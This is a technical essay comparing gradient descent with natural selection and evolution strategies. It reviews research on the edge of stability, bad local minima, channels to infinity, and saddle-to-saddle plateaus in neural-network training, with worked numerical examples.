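In simulations on artificial bowl-shaped surfaces, the slowdown followed the formula as the number of weights grew 100,000-fold. Whitelam describes the result as a scaling argument rather than a proof for real networks, whose surfaces do not curve upwards in every direction. Even a 25-fold slowdown would be impractical in pretraining, where the gradient is available and a single run can occupy thousands of chips. The result matters more for tasks where nobody can compute a gradient.

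Progress per round grows much more slowly than the number of mutants tested. If the search tests 30 mutants and keeps the best, it moves about five times as far per round as it would with one, but it has to measure the loss 30 times.

### Two parts that must change together

A well-known objection to treating gradient descent as a faster form of natural selection uses the example of a network with two identical modules, where the rest of the network works only if their outputs agree. Gradient descent can change both modules at once, but a random mutation will almost never change both in the same way, so natural selection should preserve them unchanged.

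The smallest version has one weight in each module, a and b, and the loss

L = (1 − (a + b)/2)² + 100(a − b)²

The first term is lowest when the average of a and b is 1. The second penalises any difference between them. At a = b = 0, the loss is 1 and its slope is −1 in each weight, so gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 moves both weights to 0.1.

| Change from a = b = 0 | New loss |
|---|---|
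| Both weights to 0.1 | 0.81 |
| a alone to 0.1 | 1.90 |
| a alone to 0.01 | 1.00003 |
| a alone to 0.005 | 0.9975 |

A mutation that moves *a* alone to 0.1 nearly doubles the loss, so selection rejects it. But changing one parameter by less than about 0.01 still lowers the loss. The climber can then alternate between small changes to *b* and *a*. If each change is the best possible size, 22 changes bring the loss down to 0.81.

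The learning rate of 0.1 also exaggerates gradient descent's advantage in this example. It works only because a and b start exactly equal. Each update multiplies any difference between them by −39, so a difference of one millionth grows to more than 2 within four updates. Differences shrink only if the learning rate is below 0.005. Just below that limit, gradient descent also needs 22 steps to reach a loss of 0.81, so most of its apparent advantage came from using a learning rate 20 times the safe limit.

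Gradient descent has a real advantage when the modules are larger. Suppose each module has a thousand weights, each of which must match a partner in the other module. There are now a thousand sharply curved directions instead of one. The safe learning rate is still 0.005, because it depends only on the sharpest direction. But random mutation disturbs all thousand pairs at once, so the effective rank is about 1,000 and the slowdown is about 6,000. Selection could still change matched modules, but very slowly.

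The argument also assumes that mutations can be as small as necessary. Changes to a network's weights can be, at least down to the precision of the computer's arithmetic, but the smallest change to DNA is a single letter, which can be enough to break a protein. When two parts of an organism must change together and no single mutation is small enough to help, natural selection faces a fitness valley that gradient descent on a smooth surface would not.

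### When every offspring is worse than its parent

Evolution strategies are a training method that resembles natural selection but doesn't follow Dawkins's rule that every step must be an improvement. In each round, the program makes offspring of a parent network by adding random noise to all its weights. It scores the offspring and moves the parent by the average of their noise, weighted by score. Earlier researchers used 10,000 or more offspring per round on networks with at most a few million weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues used only 30 on language models with up to eight billion (*Evolution Strategies at Scale*, 2025). They trained the models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The method raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B from 31.2% to 66.8%, while the better of two standard reinforcement learning methods raised it to 55.1%.

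In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) checked whether any offspring were better than their parent, since the natural explanation for the method's success with so few offspring and so many weights was that it finds good offspring and moves towards them. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B for 500 rounds on 800 Countdown puzzles, and separately on 800 small Sudokus, with 30 offspring per round and σ = 0.001. At first, a good share of the offspring beat their parent. Partway through, that share fell to about zero and mostly stayed there, while the parent kept improving. The same happened with another language model, OLMo 2 7B, and with a 60,000-weight network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The effect was strongest when every offspring was tested on the same large set of problems, since a small set makes it easier for a worse network to score higher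 by luck.

The update rule shows how this is possible:

θ_new = θ + (α/N) Σ Zᵢ εᵢ

θ is the parent's weights, N the number of offspring, α the step size, and εᵢ the noise that produced offspring i. Zᵢ is that offspring's score minus the average score of all the offspring, divided by their standard deviation. The parent's own score does not appear anywhere. If three offspring score 40, 42 and 44, the parent moves towards the third and away from the first, by the same amount whether its own score is 30 or 50.

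Dailey and colleagues trace the paradox to three causes. The first is curvature. Training had brought the model to a point where almost any large random change lowers its score. They took copies of the model saved at different stages of training and gave each one 300 random perturbations at several sizes. Before training, larger perturbations made the scores more varied but barely changed the average. By round 100, they consistently lowered the average. By round 500 on Sudoku, models given perturbations of the size used in training scored several standard deviations below the unperturbed model.

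The second cause is that the offspring still differ in useful ways. In seven billion dimensions, random perturbations all have almost the same length, about 84 at this σ. Curvature therefore lowers every offspring's score by a similar amount, and much of the remaining difference between their scores comes from the slope. Dailey and colleagues checked this by testing the same 300 directions at small and large sizes. The scores at the two sizes were mostly positively correlated, even when every large perturbation was worse than the parent.

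The third cause is averaging. In their model of the update, averaging keeps the uphill part at full strength, while the random parts partly cancel. The parent still moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful one, but its whole step is only about 8 units long, compared with 84 for each offspring. Because the damage from curvature grows with the square of the distance, the damage to the parent is about 1/120 of the damage to each offspring.

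Dailey and colleagues also tried values of σ between a quarter and a tenth as large, which put the offspring closer to the parent. More offspring then beat the parent, but training made much less progress. At that scale, the score jumps erratically from one setting of the weights to the next, and these jumps hide the slope.

They also tried using only the best of the 30 offspring in each round, shrinking its perturbation to the length of a normal update and moving the parent there. The model improved, but clearly less than with the weighted average. The theory suggests this is because most of the information is in the other 29 offspring. On a straight slope with exact scores, a step in the best of 30 random directions makes a little over a third as much progress as a step of the same length along the weighted average.

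Dailey and colleagues call their finding a paradigm shift, which seems too strong. In their model, the update is still an extremely noisy estimate of the gradient, and the parent climbs because the noise does little harm. The finding does refute the idea that this kind of search needs offspring better than their parent. Dawkins's rule applies to lineages, in which each organism has to survive with the body it has. In evolution strategies, the improved parent is a network that nobody tested during the round, and none of the offspring had its weights. Sexual populations are somewhat closer to evolution strategies, because they mix genes from many survivors. Ridenhour notes that the average in some evolutionary algorithms changes by the same kind of equation as the average traits of a population, with the spread of the search in place of genetic variation.

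### Training at the edge of stability

Gradient descent can also take steps that make the network worse. In the classical theory, whether this happens depends on the learning rate and the curvature of the loss. On a bowl with loss ½Sx², where S is the curvature and x is the position relative to the bottom, an update with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. The distance from the bottom shrinks if S is below 2/η, but if S is above 2/η, each step lands on the opposite side, higher than the last. The textbook advice is therefore to keep the learning rate below 2 divided by the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss surface.

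Neural networks often train right at this limit, a regime that researchers call the edge of stability. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical run, in which an image-recognition network trains with a learning rate of 0.01, which sets the limit on sharpness at 200. At first the loss falls smoothly while the sharpness rises, reaching 200 at around step 2,900. The weights then begin to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and the swings grow until the loss goes up. On a bowl-shaped loss surface they would keep growing forever, but here the sharpness suddenly drops below 200, the swings die down, and the loss starts falling again. This cycle repeats for the rest of training, while the loss trends downwards overall.

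The swings themselves reduce the sharpness. In a valley that is narrow in some places and wide in others, a ball that swings a distance x to each side of the valley floor has an extra loss of ½Sx², where S is the sharpness. This is smaller where the valley is wider, so the surface under the ball slopes slightly towards the wider part. The sideways pushes cancel out over a full swing, but the push towards the wider part is the same on both sides and adds up. Larger swings make this push stronger, so the process corrects itself.

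Cohen and colleagues used this idea to calculate the average path through the swings, which they call the central flow. The loss along this path falls steadily, and the measured loss equals it plus a varying amount from the swings. Their formula accurately predicted the smoothed training curves of several kinds of network. It applies to training that uses all the data at every step, and it assumes that sharpness tends to rise without explaining why.

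Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, set out to explain why training reaches the limit at all. He starts from an exact formula for one step:

change in loss = −(d²/2η)(2 − ηr)

Here d is the length of the step and r is the average curvature along it. The loss falls only if r is below 2/η. In the one-weight example from the first section, the loss rose because the curvature is 1, which is above the limit of 0.8 for a learning rate of 2.5.

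Litman then adds up the formula over a whole run. The total fall in the loss is limited, because the loss cannot go below its minimum. If training keeps taking substantial steps, it cannot keep lowering the loss by much each time, so the average curvature along its steps has to approach the edge, 2/η. The argument does not apply when the steps shrink toward zero. With a learning rate of 0.5, the one-weight example settles at the minimum with a curvature of 1 and never comes near the edge, which is 4. Litman does not explain why real networks keep taking substantial steps.

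Other recent theory deals with simpler models. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (2026) describes losses that curve gently in one direction and sharply in others. The loss falls along the gentle direction while the weights swing across the sharp ones. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2026) studies a single-layer classifier. Training is unstable at first, for a number of steps roughly proportional to the learning rate. After that the loss falls at every step, and falls faster with larger learning rates, which can make up for the earlier increases in loss.

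### Whether training needs the bad steps

Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Flatland*, compared training with and without Dawkins's rule. They trained several image-recognition networks on 5,000 pictures at a time, and a program chose the size of each step. One version of the program accepted a step only if the loss fell, while another allowed the loss to rise for a while, within a limit. Under the strict rule, the networks moved into ever sharper regions and the steps kept shrinking. Under the looser rule, training ran at the edge of stability from the start, and the sharpness stayed low.

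The looser rule did not always help. Some runs went straight to the flattest regions of the surface, which turned out to be saddle points, and learned little there for many steps. These runs succeeded when Galli and colleagues capped the step size, so that the networks passed through slightly sharper valleys. The experiments suggest that training suffers if every bad step is forbidden or if very large ones are allowed.

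These networks were small, and each step used all the data. Language models train on a different random batch of text at each step, so the slope is noisy. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined more than 100 pretraining runs of models with 43 million to 787 million weights. At over 3,000 points in these runs, they replaced the loss surface with a simple curved approximation and simulated training on it at different learning rates. At many of these points, the simulation was stable at the actual learning rate but became unstable at a slightly higher one. In a typical case, a 20% increase was enough.

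The edge of stability was common in these runs, but it disappeared when the batches were small and when the learning rate became low enough towards the end of training. Cai and colleagues also found that the surface nearly always curved downwards in some directions, though less than a tenth as strongly as it curved upwards in the sharpest one. One learning rate far past the edge, about ten times the estimated limit, led to a worse final loss.

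The loss can rise more sharply in larger runs. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of language models with up to 375 billion weights, describes sudden spikes in the loss that recurred during pretraining, sometimes late in the run. The spikes were hard to predict from the steepness of the slope. The developers sometimes discarded the worsened model and resumed training from an earlier saved copy, which added the selection that gradient descent lacks.

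In theory, evolution can overshoot too. Ridenhour shows that if a trait's inherited variance is more than 2 divided by the curvature of log fitness, the average trait jumps past the peak and lands further from it than it started. This is the same condition as for gradient descent, with variance in place of the learning rate. In one of his examples, a population overshoots so far that it crosses a valley and settles on a lower peak. Overshooting may be rare in nature, though. In the usual textbook model, where fitness falls off as a bell curve around an ideal trait, more variance also flattens the surface of average fitness, so the product of variance and curvature always stays below 1 and the population approaches the peak from one side.

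### The remaining differences and how to test them

For small changes on a smooth surface, trying variants and computing a direction differ mostly in how much computation they need. Gradient descent gets a slope for every weight from one calculation, while selection gets a single score for each variant. Whitelam's formula predicts how much this should matter. Researchers could test the prediction on a real network by building in matched modules of increasing size, as in the two-module example, and training the network both by mutation and by gradient descent. The gap between the two methods should widen in proportion to the number of matched pairs. If it does not, curvature measured at a single point is a poor guide to what mutations do.

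Selection also works on scores that have no usable slope. When a program can only pass or fail a test, a mutation can still turn a failing program into a passing one. Gradient descent can't use such a score unless someone replaces it with a smoother one. It can also take a step that makes the score suddenly worse, which testing the new weights would have revealed.

Gradient descent also differs from natural selection in that it keeps steps that raise the loss. To find out whether language models need these steps, developers could train two copies of a model with the same amount of computation and, in one copy, reverse every step that raises the loss on a large fixed sample of text. Based on the results of Galli and colleagues, this copy should drift into sharp regions and slow down. If it learned just as well, the swings at the edge of stability would be a side effect of large learning rates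 rather than a means of progress. The small-batch runs that never reach the edge already show that language models can learn without it, but not whether they learn as efficiently.

Finally, natural selection acts on a population of many designs, while an ordinary training run has only one. Evolution strategies do not change this, because they merge the offspring into a single parent after every round, although they may affect how many different problems the finished model can solve. Some researchers doubt that training should be compared with evolution, which they think is more like designing a system that learns. But if the comparison holds, the lack of a population should make training more fragile. A population can keep improving when one lineage is stuck on a low peak, because another may be climbing a higher one, but a single network stuck on a low peak can improve only by leaving that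 peak.

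## Whether local optima stop large neural networks

Large networks seldom seem to get stuck in poor local optima. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) note in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* that people who train networks usually find good solutions, although the shape of the loss surface does not obviously guarantee it. A common explanation is that a surface with millions of dimensions nearly always has a direction that lowers the loss. Good evidence supports this for some kinds of network, but the simplest argument for it is weak, and small networks do get trapped.

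### The counting argument

The simplest argument puts numbers on Fisher's objection to Wright. With n weights, a level point is a local minimum only if all n main curvatures are upward. If each curvature were the toss of a fair coin, the chance of that would be

1/2ⁿ

If the loss at a level point were equally likely to curve up or down in each direction, independently of the others, the chance of it curving up in every direction, which would make the point a local minimum, would be about one in a thousand for 10 weights and one in 10³⁰ for 100. For a million weights, it would be one in a number with more than 300,000 digits. Almost every level point would be a saddle point.

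At a level point, upward curvature is more likely where the loss is low. For example, if the loss is the sum of the squared weights, the surface is a bowl with only one level point, where it curves upward in every direction however many weights there are. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) describes how physicists worked out the odds for random surfaces. At level points of middling height, the curvatures are spread evenly around zero. They shift toward positive values at lower level points, until all are positive at the bottom, and toward negative values at higher ones. Minima are therefore exponentially rare far above the lowest point, but not close to it.

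The coins are not independent either. The shift changes the odds for all directions, and the curvatures depend on one another even without it. With two weights, the main curvatures are m + r and m − r, where m is their average and r is half the gap between them. Both are positive only if m is greater than r. For the random matrices that physicists usually use, with no shift, this happens about 15% of the time, compared with 25% for two fair coins both landing heads.

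Even a correct count of minima would not show where training ends, because gradient descent does not pick a level point at random. Suppose that each weight adds its own term to the loss, and that each term has two dips with a hump between them, one dip deeper than the other. A surface with n such weights has 3ⁿ level points, of which 2ⁿ are minima. With 100 weights, only one level point in about 4 × 10¹⁷ is a minimum, but gradient descent with small steps ends in a minimum from practically every starting point. If half of the starting values for each weight lead to the deeper dip, the chance of reaching the best minimum is one in 2¹⁰⁰. The weights of a real network do not act separately, but the example shows that gradient descent can end in a minimum practically every time even when minima are extremely rare among level points.

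### Two papers from 2014

Dauphin and colleagues tested the physicists' prediction on small networks, using two standard collections of pictures, one of handwritten digits and one of objects, shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. They searched for level points with Newton's method, which can converge to saddle points as well as minima. They started it from weights saved during training and, for the digits, also from random weights. As predicted, level points with a higher loss had a larger share of downward curvatures. However, the curvatures did not follow the exact distribution in the theory, and a great many were close to zero. The search found only level points near its starting positions, and these points may not be typical of the whole surface.

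Dauphin and colleagues also showed that a run can stall without being in a minimum. Gradient descent on a network with seven hidden layers stopped making progress at an error of 1.0. They then switched to a method they had designed to move quickly in directions where the error curves downward, and the error fell to 0.57, below the previous record of 0.69.

In the same year, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, linked neural networks to spin glasses, which are models of magnets whose atoms push and pull one another in random, conflicting ways. The minima of a spin glass's energy surface, and the saddle points with only a few ways down, lie in layers just above the lowest energy. If a network's loss behaves in the same way, any minimum that training reaches will almost certainly be a good one. In their experiments with small networks, the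 final loss varied less from run to run as the networks grew.

The link to spin glasses depends on strong assumptions. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) lists some of them, including restricting the task to two classes and confining the weights to a sphere. The derivation also treats quantities inside the network as independent, although they come from the same data and weights. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, point out that nobody has verified the assumptions for networks in practical use. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, removed the restriction on the type of neuron and concluded that the comparison has strengths and weaknesses. The spin glass shows how a surface could have many minima and hardly any bad ones, but it does not establish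 that a real network's surface is like that.

### How an extra neuron opens a way down

A better argument starts from the structure of the network. A network is overparameterised when it has more neurons or weights than its task requires. Suppose a network has settled in a local minimum, and someone replaces one of its neurons with two copies. Both copies keep the original input weights, but they split the original output weight, a, into γa and (1 − γ)a. The network's output is the same for every value of γ, so the single minimum becomes a line of points with equal loss.

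The larger network can also move the input weights of the two copies apart, which the smaller one could not do. Let s be a small change in the input weights. If the first copy moves by (1 − γ)s and the second by −γs, their effects on the output cancel to first order. The remaining effect changes the loss by about

½ γ(1 − γ) sᵀBs

The matrix B depends on the network's current errors and on how sharply the original neuron's response bends. If sᵀBs is positive for some directions s and negative for others, then for any γ other than 0 and 1 some direction lowers the loss, so those points on the line are saddle points. Part of the line can remain a minimum only if sᵀBs has the same sign in every direction. This resembles the counting argument, but the number of signs that must agree is the number of input weights of a single neuron instead of the number of weights in the network.

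Martinelli and colleagues checked how often training ends on the parts of these lines that remain minima. They trained networks of one to five neurons without biases, the adjustable constants that neurons usually add to their inputs. Between 10% and 30% of the runs that converged ended there. When the neurons had biases, almost none did. In networks with several layers or several outputs, such minima must also meet a second condition, which makes them very unlikely.

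Copying neurons deals only with minima inherited from a smaller network, and a larger network can have new ones. Mathematicians have ruled those out too for networks that are wide enough compared with their training data. The reason is easiest to see when the last hidden layer has as many neurons as there are training examples. Unless the neurons' responses duplicate one another, some choice of output weights fits every example exactly. The squared loss is bowl-shaped when only the output weights vary, so it can be level only at its lowest point, which is zero. This result doesn't cover language models, which train on trillions of tokens and have no layer anywhere near that wide.

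There is also a proof that deep linear networks, whose neurons only add up their weighted inputs, have no bad minima, whatever their width. But Huang and Deng note that the proof applies to squared loss and does not extend to the loss that language models use. Linear networks with more than three layers can also have saddle points with no downward curvature, which are harder for gradient descent to leave.

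### Low-loss paths between solutions

Training the same network from two different random starts produces very different weights. The loss usually rises along a straight line between the two solutions, but researchers have found curved paths between such solutions along which the loss stays low. Huang and Deng describe this mode connectivity as a sign that the solutions belong to one connected region.

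Part of the explanation is that many settings of the weights produce the same function. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their weights, does not change what the network computes. A layer of 100 neurons therefore has about 10¹⁵⁸ equivalent arrangements. Many networks also use ReLU neurons, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the input weights of such a neuron and halving its output weights leaves the function unchanged, so a solution is part of a continuous curve of equally good settings.

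Huang and Deng also describe a proof by the mathematician Quynh Nguyen for sufficiently overparameterised networks with ReLU or similar neurons. It shows that, for any level of loss, all the settings at or below that level form one connected region. This rules out any pit with rising sides all round and a floor above the best loss, because the settings inside it would form a separate region. A training run could still stop on flat ground.

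Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, argues that the usual theories do not explain mode connectivity in practical networks. He trained networks on images, speech and text, and split some runs in two partway through. If the split came late enough, a straight line of low loss joined the two final networks. Runs with no shared beginning had no such line between them, even if the rest of their training was the same.

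Low-loss paths show that no high-loss barrier separates the solutions that training finds. But such paths could also connect mediocre solutions, so they do not establish that training finds the best ones available.

### Small networks that do get trapped

To tell whether a minimum is bad, researchers need to know how low the loss can go. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) trained one network to imitate another of the same design, so a solution with zero loss was sure to exist. The target network summed the outputs of 6 to 20 ReLU neurons whose weight vectors were at right angles to one another. The inputs were drawn from a normal distribution and the loss was averaged over all possible inputs, so the proofs about networks that are wide compared with their data did not apply.

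Safran and Shamir proved that bad minima exist at every size from 6 to 20 neurons. Gradient descent gets close to a minimum without landing exactly on it, so they ran it until the slope had almost vanished. They then used exact arithmetic to confirm that the surface curved upward in every direction and that the curvature could not change much nearby. The loss is therefore higher everywhere on a small sphere around the point than at its centre, so the sphere must contain a minimum. They also checked that the loss there was too high for it to be the perfect solution.

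Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts at each network size. It ended in one of these minima in 0.3% of runs with 6 neurons, 35% with 10 and 94% with 20. These networks are very small, with 36 weights at the smallest size and 400 at the largest.

The trapped networks were still close to perfect, however. Their average loss was between 0.02 and 0.033, where a perfect copy would have a loss of zero. With 20 neurons, a network that always gave the average output would have a loss of about 3.4, so the loss of a typical trapped network of that size was about 99% lower.

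### Neurons that point the wrong way

In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) worked out what these minima look like. The loss in this setup depends only on the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors and the angles between them. Huang and colleagues assumed a symmetrical pattern they had seen in simulations, which reduced the problem to 11 equations, however many inputs the network has.

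In a bad minimum, one or more neurons point away from the target neurons they should be copying, and the others compensate. In Safran and Shamir's six-neuron example, five neurons each have a weight of 0.99 in the direction of their own target, where 1 would be exact. The sixth has a weight of −0.60 in its target's direction, and each of the other five has a weight of 0.31 in that same direction. Turning the sixth neuron all the way round and readjusting the rest would give a perfect copy, but a small turn increases the loss because the other neurons' weights are adjusted to its current direction.

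The loss at a minimum depends on how many neurons are reversed, and the final losses of 10,000 simulated runs clustered around the predicted values. Safran and Shamir used the same setup, so the average losses they measured are mixtures of these values.

The table gives the share of runs that got trapped, first when the learning network had as many neurons as the target and then when it had one more.

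| Neurons in target | Same size, Safran and Shamir | Same size, Huang and colleagues | One extra neuron, Safran and Shamir | One extra neuron, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 13.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 33.3% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 78.0% | 10.1% | 18.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 92.5% | 49.1% | 51.5% |

Adding one neuron helps a great deal in small networks but much less in larger ones. Huang and colleagues found that it eliminates the minima in which one neuron is reversed, but some minima with two or more reversed neurons remain. These remaining minima are not copies of old minima with a spare neuron added, so the argument about duplicated neurons does not apply to them.

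None of Safran and Shamir's runs got trapped when the network had two or more extra neurons, at sizes up to 20. Huang and colleagues report that, for a network with two extra neurons and a 17-neuron target, 99.6% of runs reached the perfect solution in one set of results and 77.5% did in another.

Training the output weights as well made almost no difference when the network had no extra neurons. In a few runs with a smooth, S-shaped activation function instead of ReLU, the networks still ended in local minima, but none had reversed neurons.

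It is hard to say how many extra neurons a large model would need. The number probably grows with the size of the target, since one extra neuron was nearly always enough for a target with 8 neurons but failed half the time for a target with 19. For a language model, nobody knows how many neurons the best possible predictor of text would have. Larger models keep reaching lower losses, which suggests that present models have fewer neurons than they could use. A model can have far more weights than it needs to memorise a small dataset and still have no more than it needs for the task its developers want it to learn.

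### Channels to infinity

In some training runs that seem to have reached a minimum, the loss is still falling, but too slowly to notice. Martinelli and colleagues found this when they trained 4,420 small networks, with one to three hidden layers and between 2 and 16 neurons in each, to reproduce mathematical functions. In some of the networks, the input weights of two neurons became more and more alike, while their output weights grew without limit, one positive and the other negative. They call the paths these networks followed "channels to infinity".

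A pair of neurons with a single input, x, shows why this can lower the loss. Let their input weights be w + ε and w − ε, and their output weights 1/(2ε) and −1/(2ε). Together they output

[σ((w + ε)x) − σ((w − ε)x)] / 2ε

where σ is the response of a neuron. As ε shrinks, this approaches xσ′(wx), where σ′ is the slope of the response. In general, two neurons with finite weights can only approximate that function. If the network needs it, the best setting is infinitely far away. Progress towards it becomes extremely slow, because each time the output weights double, the slope of the loss along the channel falls to about an eighth.

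The loss surface also curves more and more sharply across the channel. Gradient descent eventually reaches the edge of stability and cannot go further without a lower learning rate, so the run looks as if it has settled in a flat minimum.

Martinelli and colleagues report that training had a substantial chance of ending in a channel on every task they tried, and a higher chance when the function to be learned was rougher. The losses there were similar to those at ordinary minima, and in one example with two neurons, the best solution was at the end of a channel. They expect large models to have channels too, but had not yet measured how common they are. The finding weakens the case that training gets trapped, since some apparent minima are not minima. It also means that a flat training curve and a tiny slope are not enough to identify a minimum.

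### Absent, rare or out of reach

People often treat three claims about bad minima as one: that they do not exist, that they are rare, and that training does not reach them.

Mathematicians have proved that bad local minima do not exist in linear networks with squared loss, or in networks that are wide enough relative to the size of their training set, but they do exist in small ReLU networks. There is no proof either way for large language models.

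Bad minima are rare on random surfaces, and the small image networks that Dauphin and colleagues studied showed the same trend. But how common an endpoint is doesn't reliably predict how often a search will reach it. Most peaks in the bacterial gene's landscape were low, yet most climbs reached a high one. In the 20-neuron networks, 94% of runs ended in bad minima, even if those minima were only a small share of the points where the slope is zero.

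Bad local minima matter in practice only if training reaches them. It usually does in ReLU networks of 12 to 20 neurons with no more than they need, but it did not in Safran and Shamir's runs when the networks had two or more extra neurons. The evidence for large networks is indirect. Cai and colleagues examined language models during pretraining and found that the loss surface nearly always curved downwards in some directions, so the models were not in a minimum. They could still have been heading for a poor one. Repeated runs of a large model reach similar losses, but this does not show that they avoid bad minima, because the trapped 20-neuron networks also ended with similar losses, all slightly too high.

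A large-scale version of Safran and Shamir's experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could train a language model from random weights to reproduce the next-token probabilities of a trained model with the same design and a billion weights. Since the trained model's own weights would give a perfect copy, they would know exactly how far the second model fell short. They would lower the learning rate until progress stopped, then measure the slope and the most downward curvature on a large fixed sample of text. Downward curvature would mean that the model was near a saddle point, and steadily growing pairs of opposite weights would suggest a channel. If they found neither, and the slope had vanished, the model would be in a bad minimum, and the shortfall would measure how much worse that minimum was than a perfect copy.

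They could then repeat the experiment with 1% and 10% more neurons in each layer. If adding 1% removed the shortfall, bad minima would matter only for models with almost no extra neurons. If the shortfall remained at 10%, bad minima would be a practical problem for large models, though perhaps a minor one if the shortfall was as small as in the 20-neuron networks.

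## Whether a plateau is a stall or hidden progress

During a long plateau, the weights sometimes change steadily in a way that will soon lower the loss, and sometimes they make no progress. Even in a network with only two weights, the weights can change a lot while the loss stays flat.

### Two weights near a saddle point

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight, a, and multiplies the result by a second weight, b. It has one training example, with an input of 1 and a correct output of 1, so the loss is

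L = ½(1 − ab)²

At a = b = 0, the slope of the loss is zero in both weights. Near that point the loss is about ½ − ab, which falls if both weights move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions, so the origin is a saddle point.

Let both weights start at a small value, ε. If the steps are very small, gradient descent follows a smooth path, and time can stand for the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The two weights stay equal, and each grows at the rate

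da/dt = (1 − ab)b

While ab is close to zero, this is almost the same as da/dt = a, which is exponential growth. The product p = ab follows an S-shaped logistic curve,

dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)

and reaches one half after a time of about ln(1/ε). For ε = 0.01, that is 4.6 units, or about 460 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. For ε = one millionth, it is 13.8 units. Starting 10,000 times closer to the saddle point only triples the wait.

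| Time | Each weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.499 |
| 2 | 0.074 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.197 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 0.479 | 0.297 |
| 5 | 0.829 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.002 |

In the first two units of time, the weights grow more than sevenfold while the loss falls by about 1%. The loss depends on the product of the weights, which stays tiny while both are small. The weights grow at nearly the same percentage rate throughout the plateau, which ends when their product becomes large enough to affect the loss noticeably.

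A network with several things to learn can pass through several plateaus. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, study networks whose target splits into separate features, each with its own strength, s. In a two-layer network whose layers match each other suitably, the learned amount of a feature, p, follows

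dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

This is the two-weight equation when s = 1. Suppose one feature has strength 1, another has strength ¼, and both start at p = 0.0001 (ε = 0.01). The network learns half of the stronger feature in 4.6 units of time and half of the weaker one in 15.6. The loss starts at 0.53, drops to about 0.03, and stays near that level until the weaker feature is large enough to reduce it noticeably. But the weaker feature has been growing exponentially since the start.

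### One piece of structure at a time

Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle learning. The network leaves one saddle point, the loss drops, and learning slows again near the next. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) offers a single explanation for many kinds of network. It describes each network as a collection of units, which can be neurons, filters in an image-recognition network, or attention heads, which combine information from different parts of a text.

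Copying a neuron turns a level point of a small network into level points of a larger one. The best solution a one-unit network can reach is therefore also a level point, usually a saddle point, in every wider network of the same design. Zhang and colleagues prove that such points exist for a broad class of networks, and that paths join them. If two units have identical weights, gradient descent changes both in the same way, so they stay identical and the network behaves as if it had one unit fewer. After a carefully chosen push away from a one-unit saddle point, a wide network behaves like a two-unit network as it moves to a level point of the two-unit network.

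The result is a simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple functions before complicated ones. A function is simple in this sense if a few units can express it. A linear network adds independent features one or a few at a time, and a network of ReLU neurons adds kinks to its function. If training stops early, the network lacks the pieces it would have added later.

Real training starts from random weights, without a carefully chosen push, so something has to keep it near these paths. Zhang and colleagues find two mechanisms. In linear networks, every unit turns towards the strongest feature that the network has yet to learn, because that feature grows fastest. In networks where a unit's effect depends on the square of its weights, the units compete. The simplest version of this competition is

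dv/dt = v²

where v is the size of a unit. If one unit starts at 0.01 and another at 0.008, the larger one reaches 1 after 99 units of time, when the other is still below 0.04. Under ordinary exponential growth, the first would still be only 25% larger than the second. A small lead at the start therefore decides which unit the network uses first.

The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. Adding neurons to a linear network hardly changed its plateaus, but adding attention heads to a simplified attention model shortened that model's plateaus, since more heads leave smaller gaps between the starting values. Making all the features equally strong removed every plateau after the first in the linear network but only shortened the plateaus in the attention model. Larger random starting weights shortened the plateaus in both models.

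The proofs about level points and paths cover deep networks, but the analysis of how training moves between them covers only two-layer networks and is partly heuristic. Zhang and colleagues offer a conjecture for deep networks and support it with simulations. They identify networks with tanh neurons, which have a smooth S-shaped response, as an exception. These networks begin by learning one direction, but this does not put them on a path to a one-unit saddle point, so they probably do not generally learn in these stages. Networks that start with large random weights generally do not either.

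Other work on deep networks also proves more about the start of training than about what follows. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot analysed how ReLU networks with small starting weights leave the origin. Along the best escape route, one direction in each deeper layer is stronger than any other by a factor of at least the fourth root of the layer's number, which is 2 for the sixteenth layer.

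In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, Kumar and Haupt (2025) studied training near later saddle points, where some neurons are already in use and the others have weights close to zero. They proved that the small weights stay small for a long time but settle into particular directions. These directions determine which neurons grow after the escape, and therefore what the network learns next. In their experiments, training then moved close to another saddle point of the same type. They could not prove that this happens, and they describe saddle-to-saddle learning over a whole run in deeper networks as an open problem.

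### How long the first plateau lasts in a deep network

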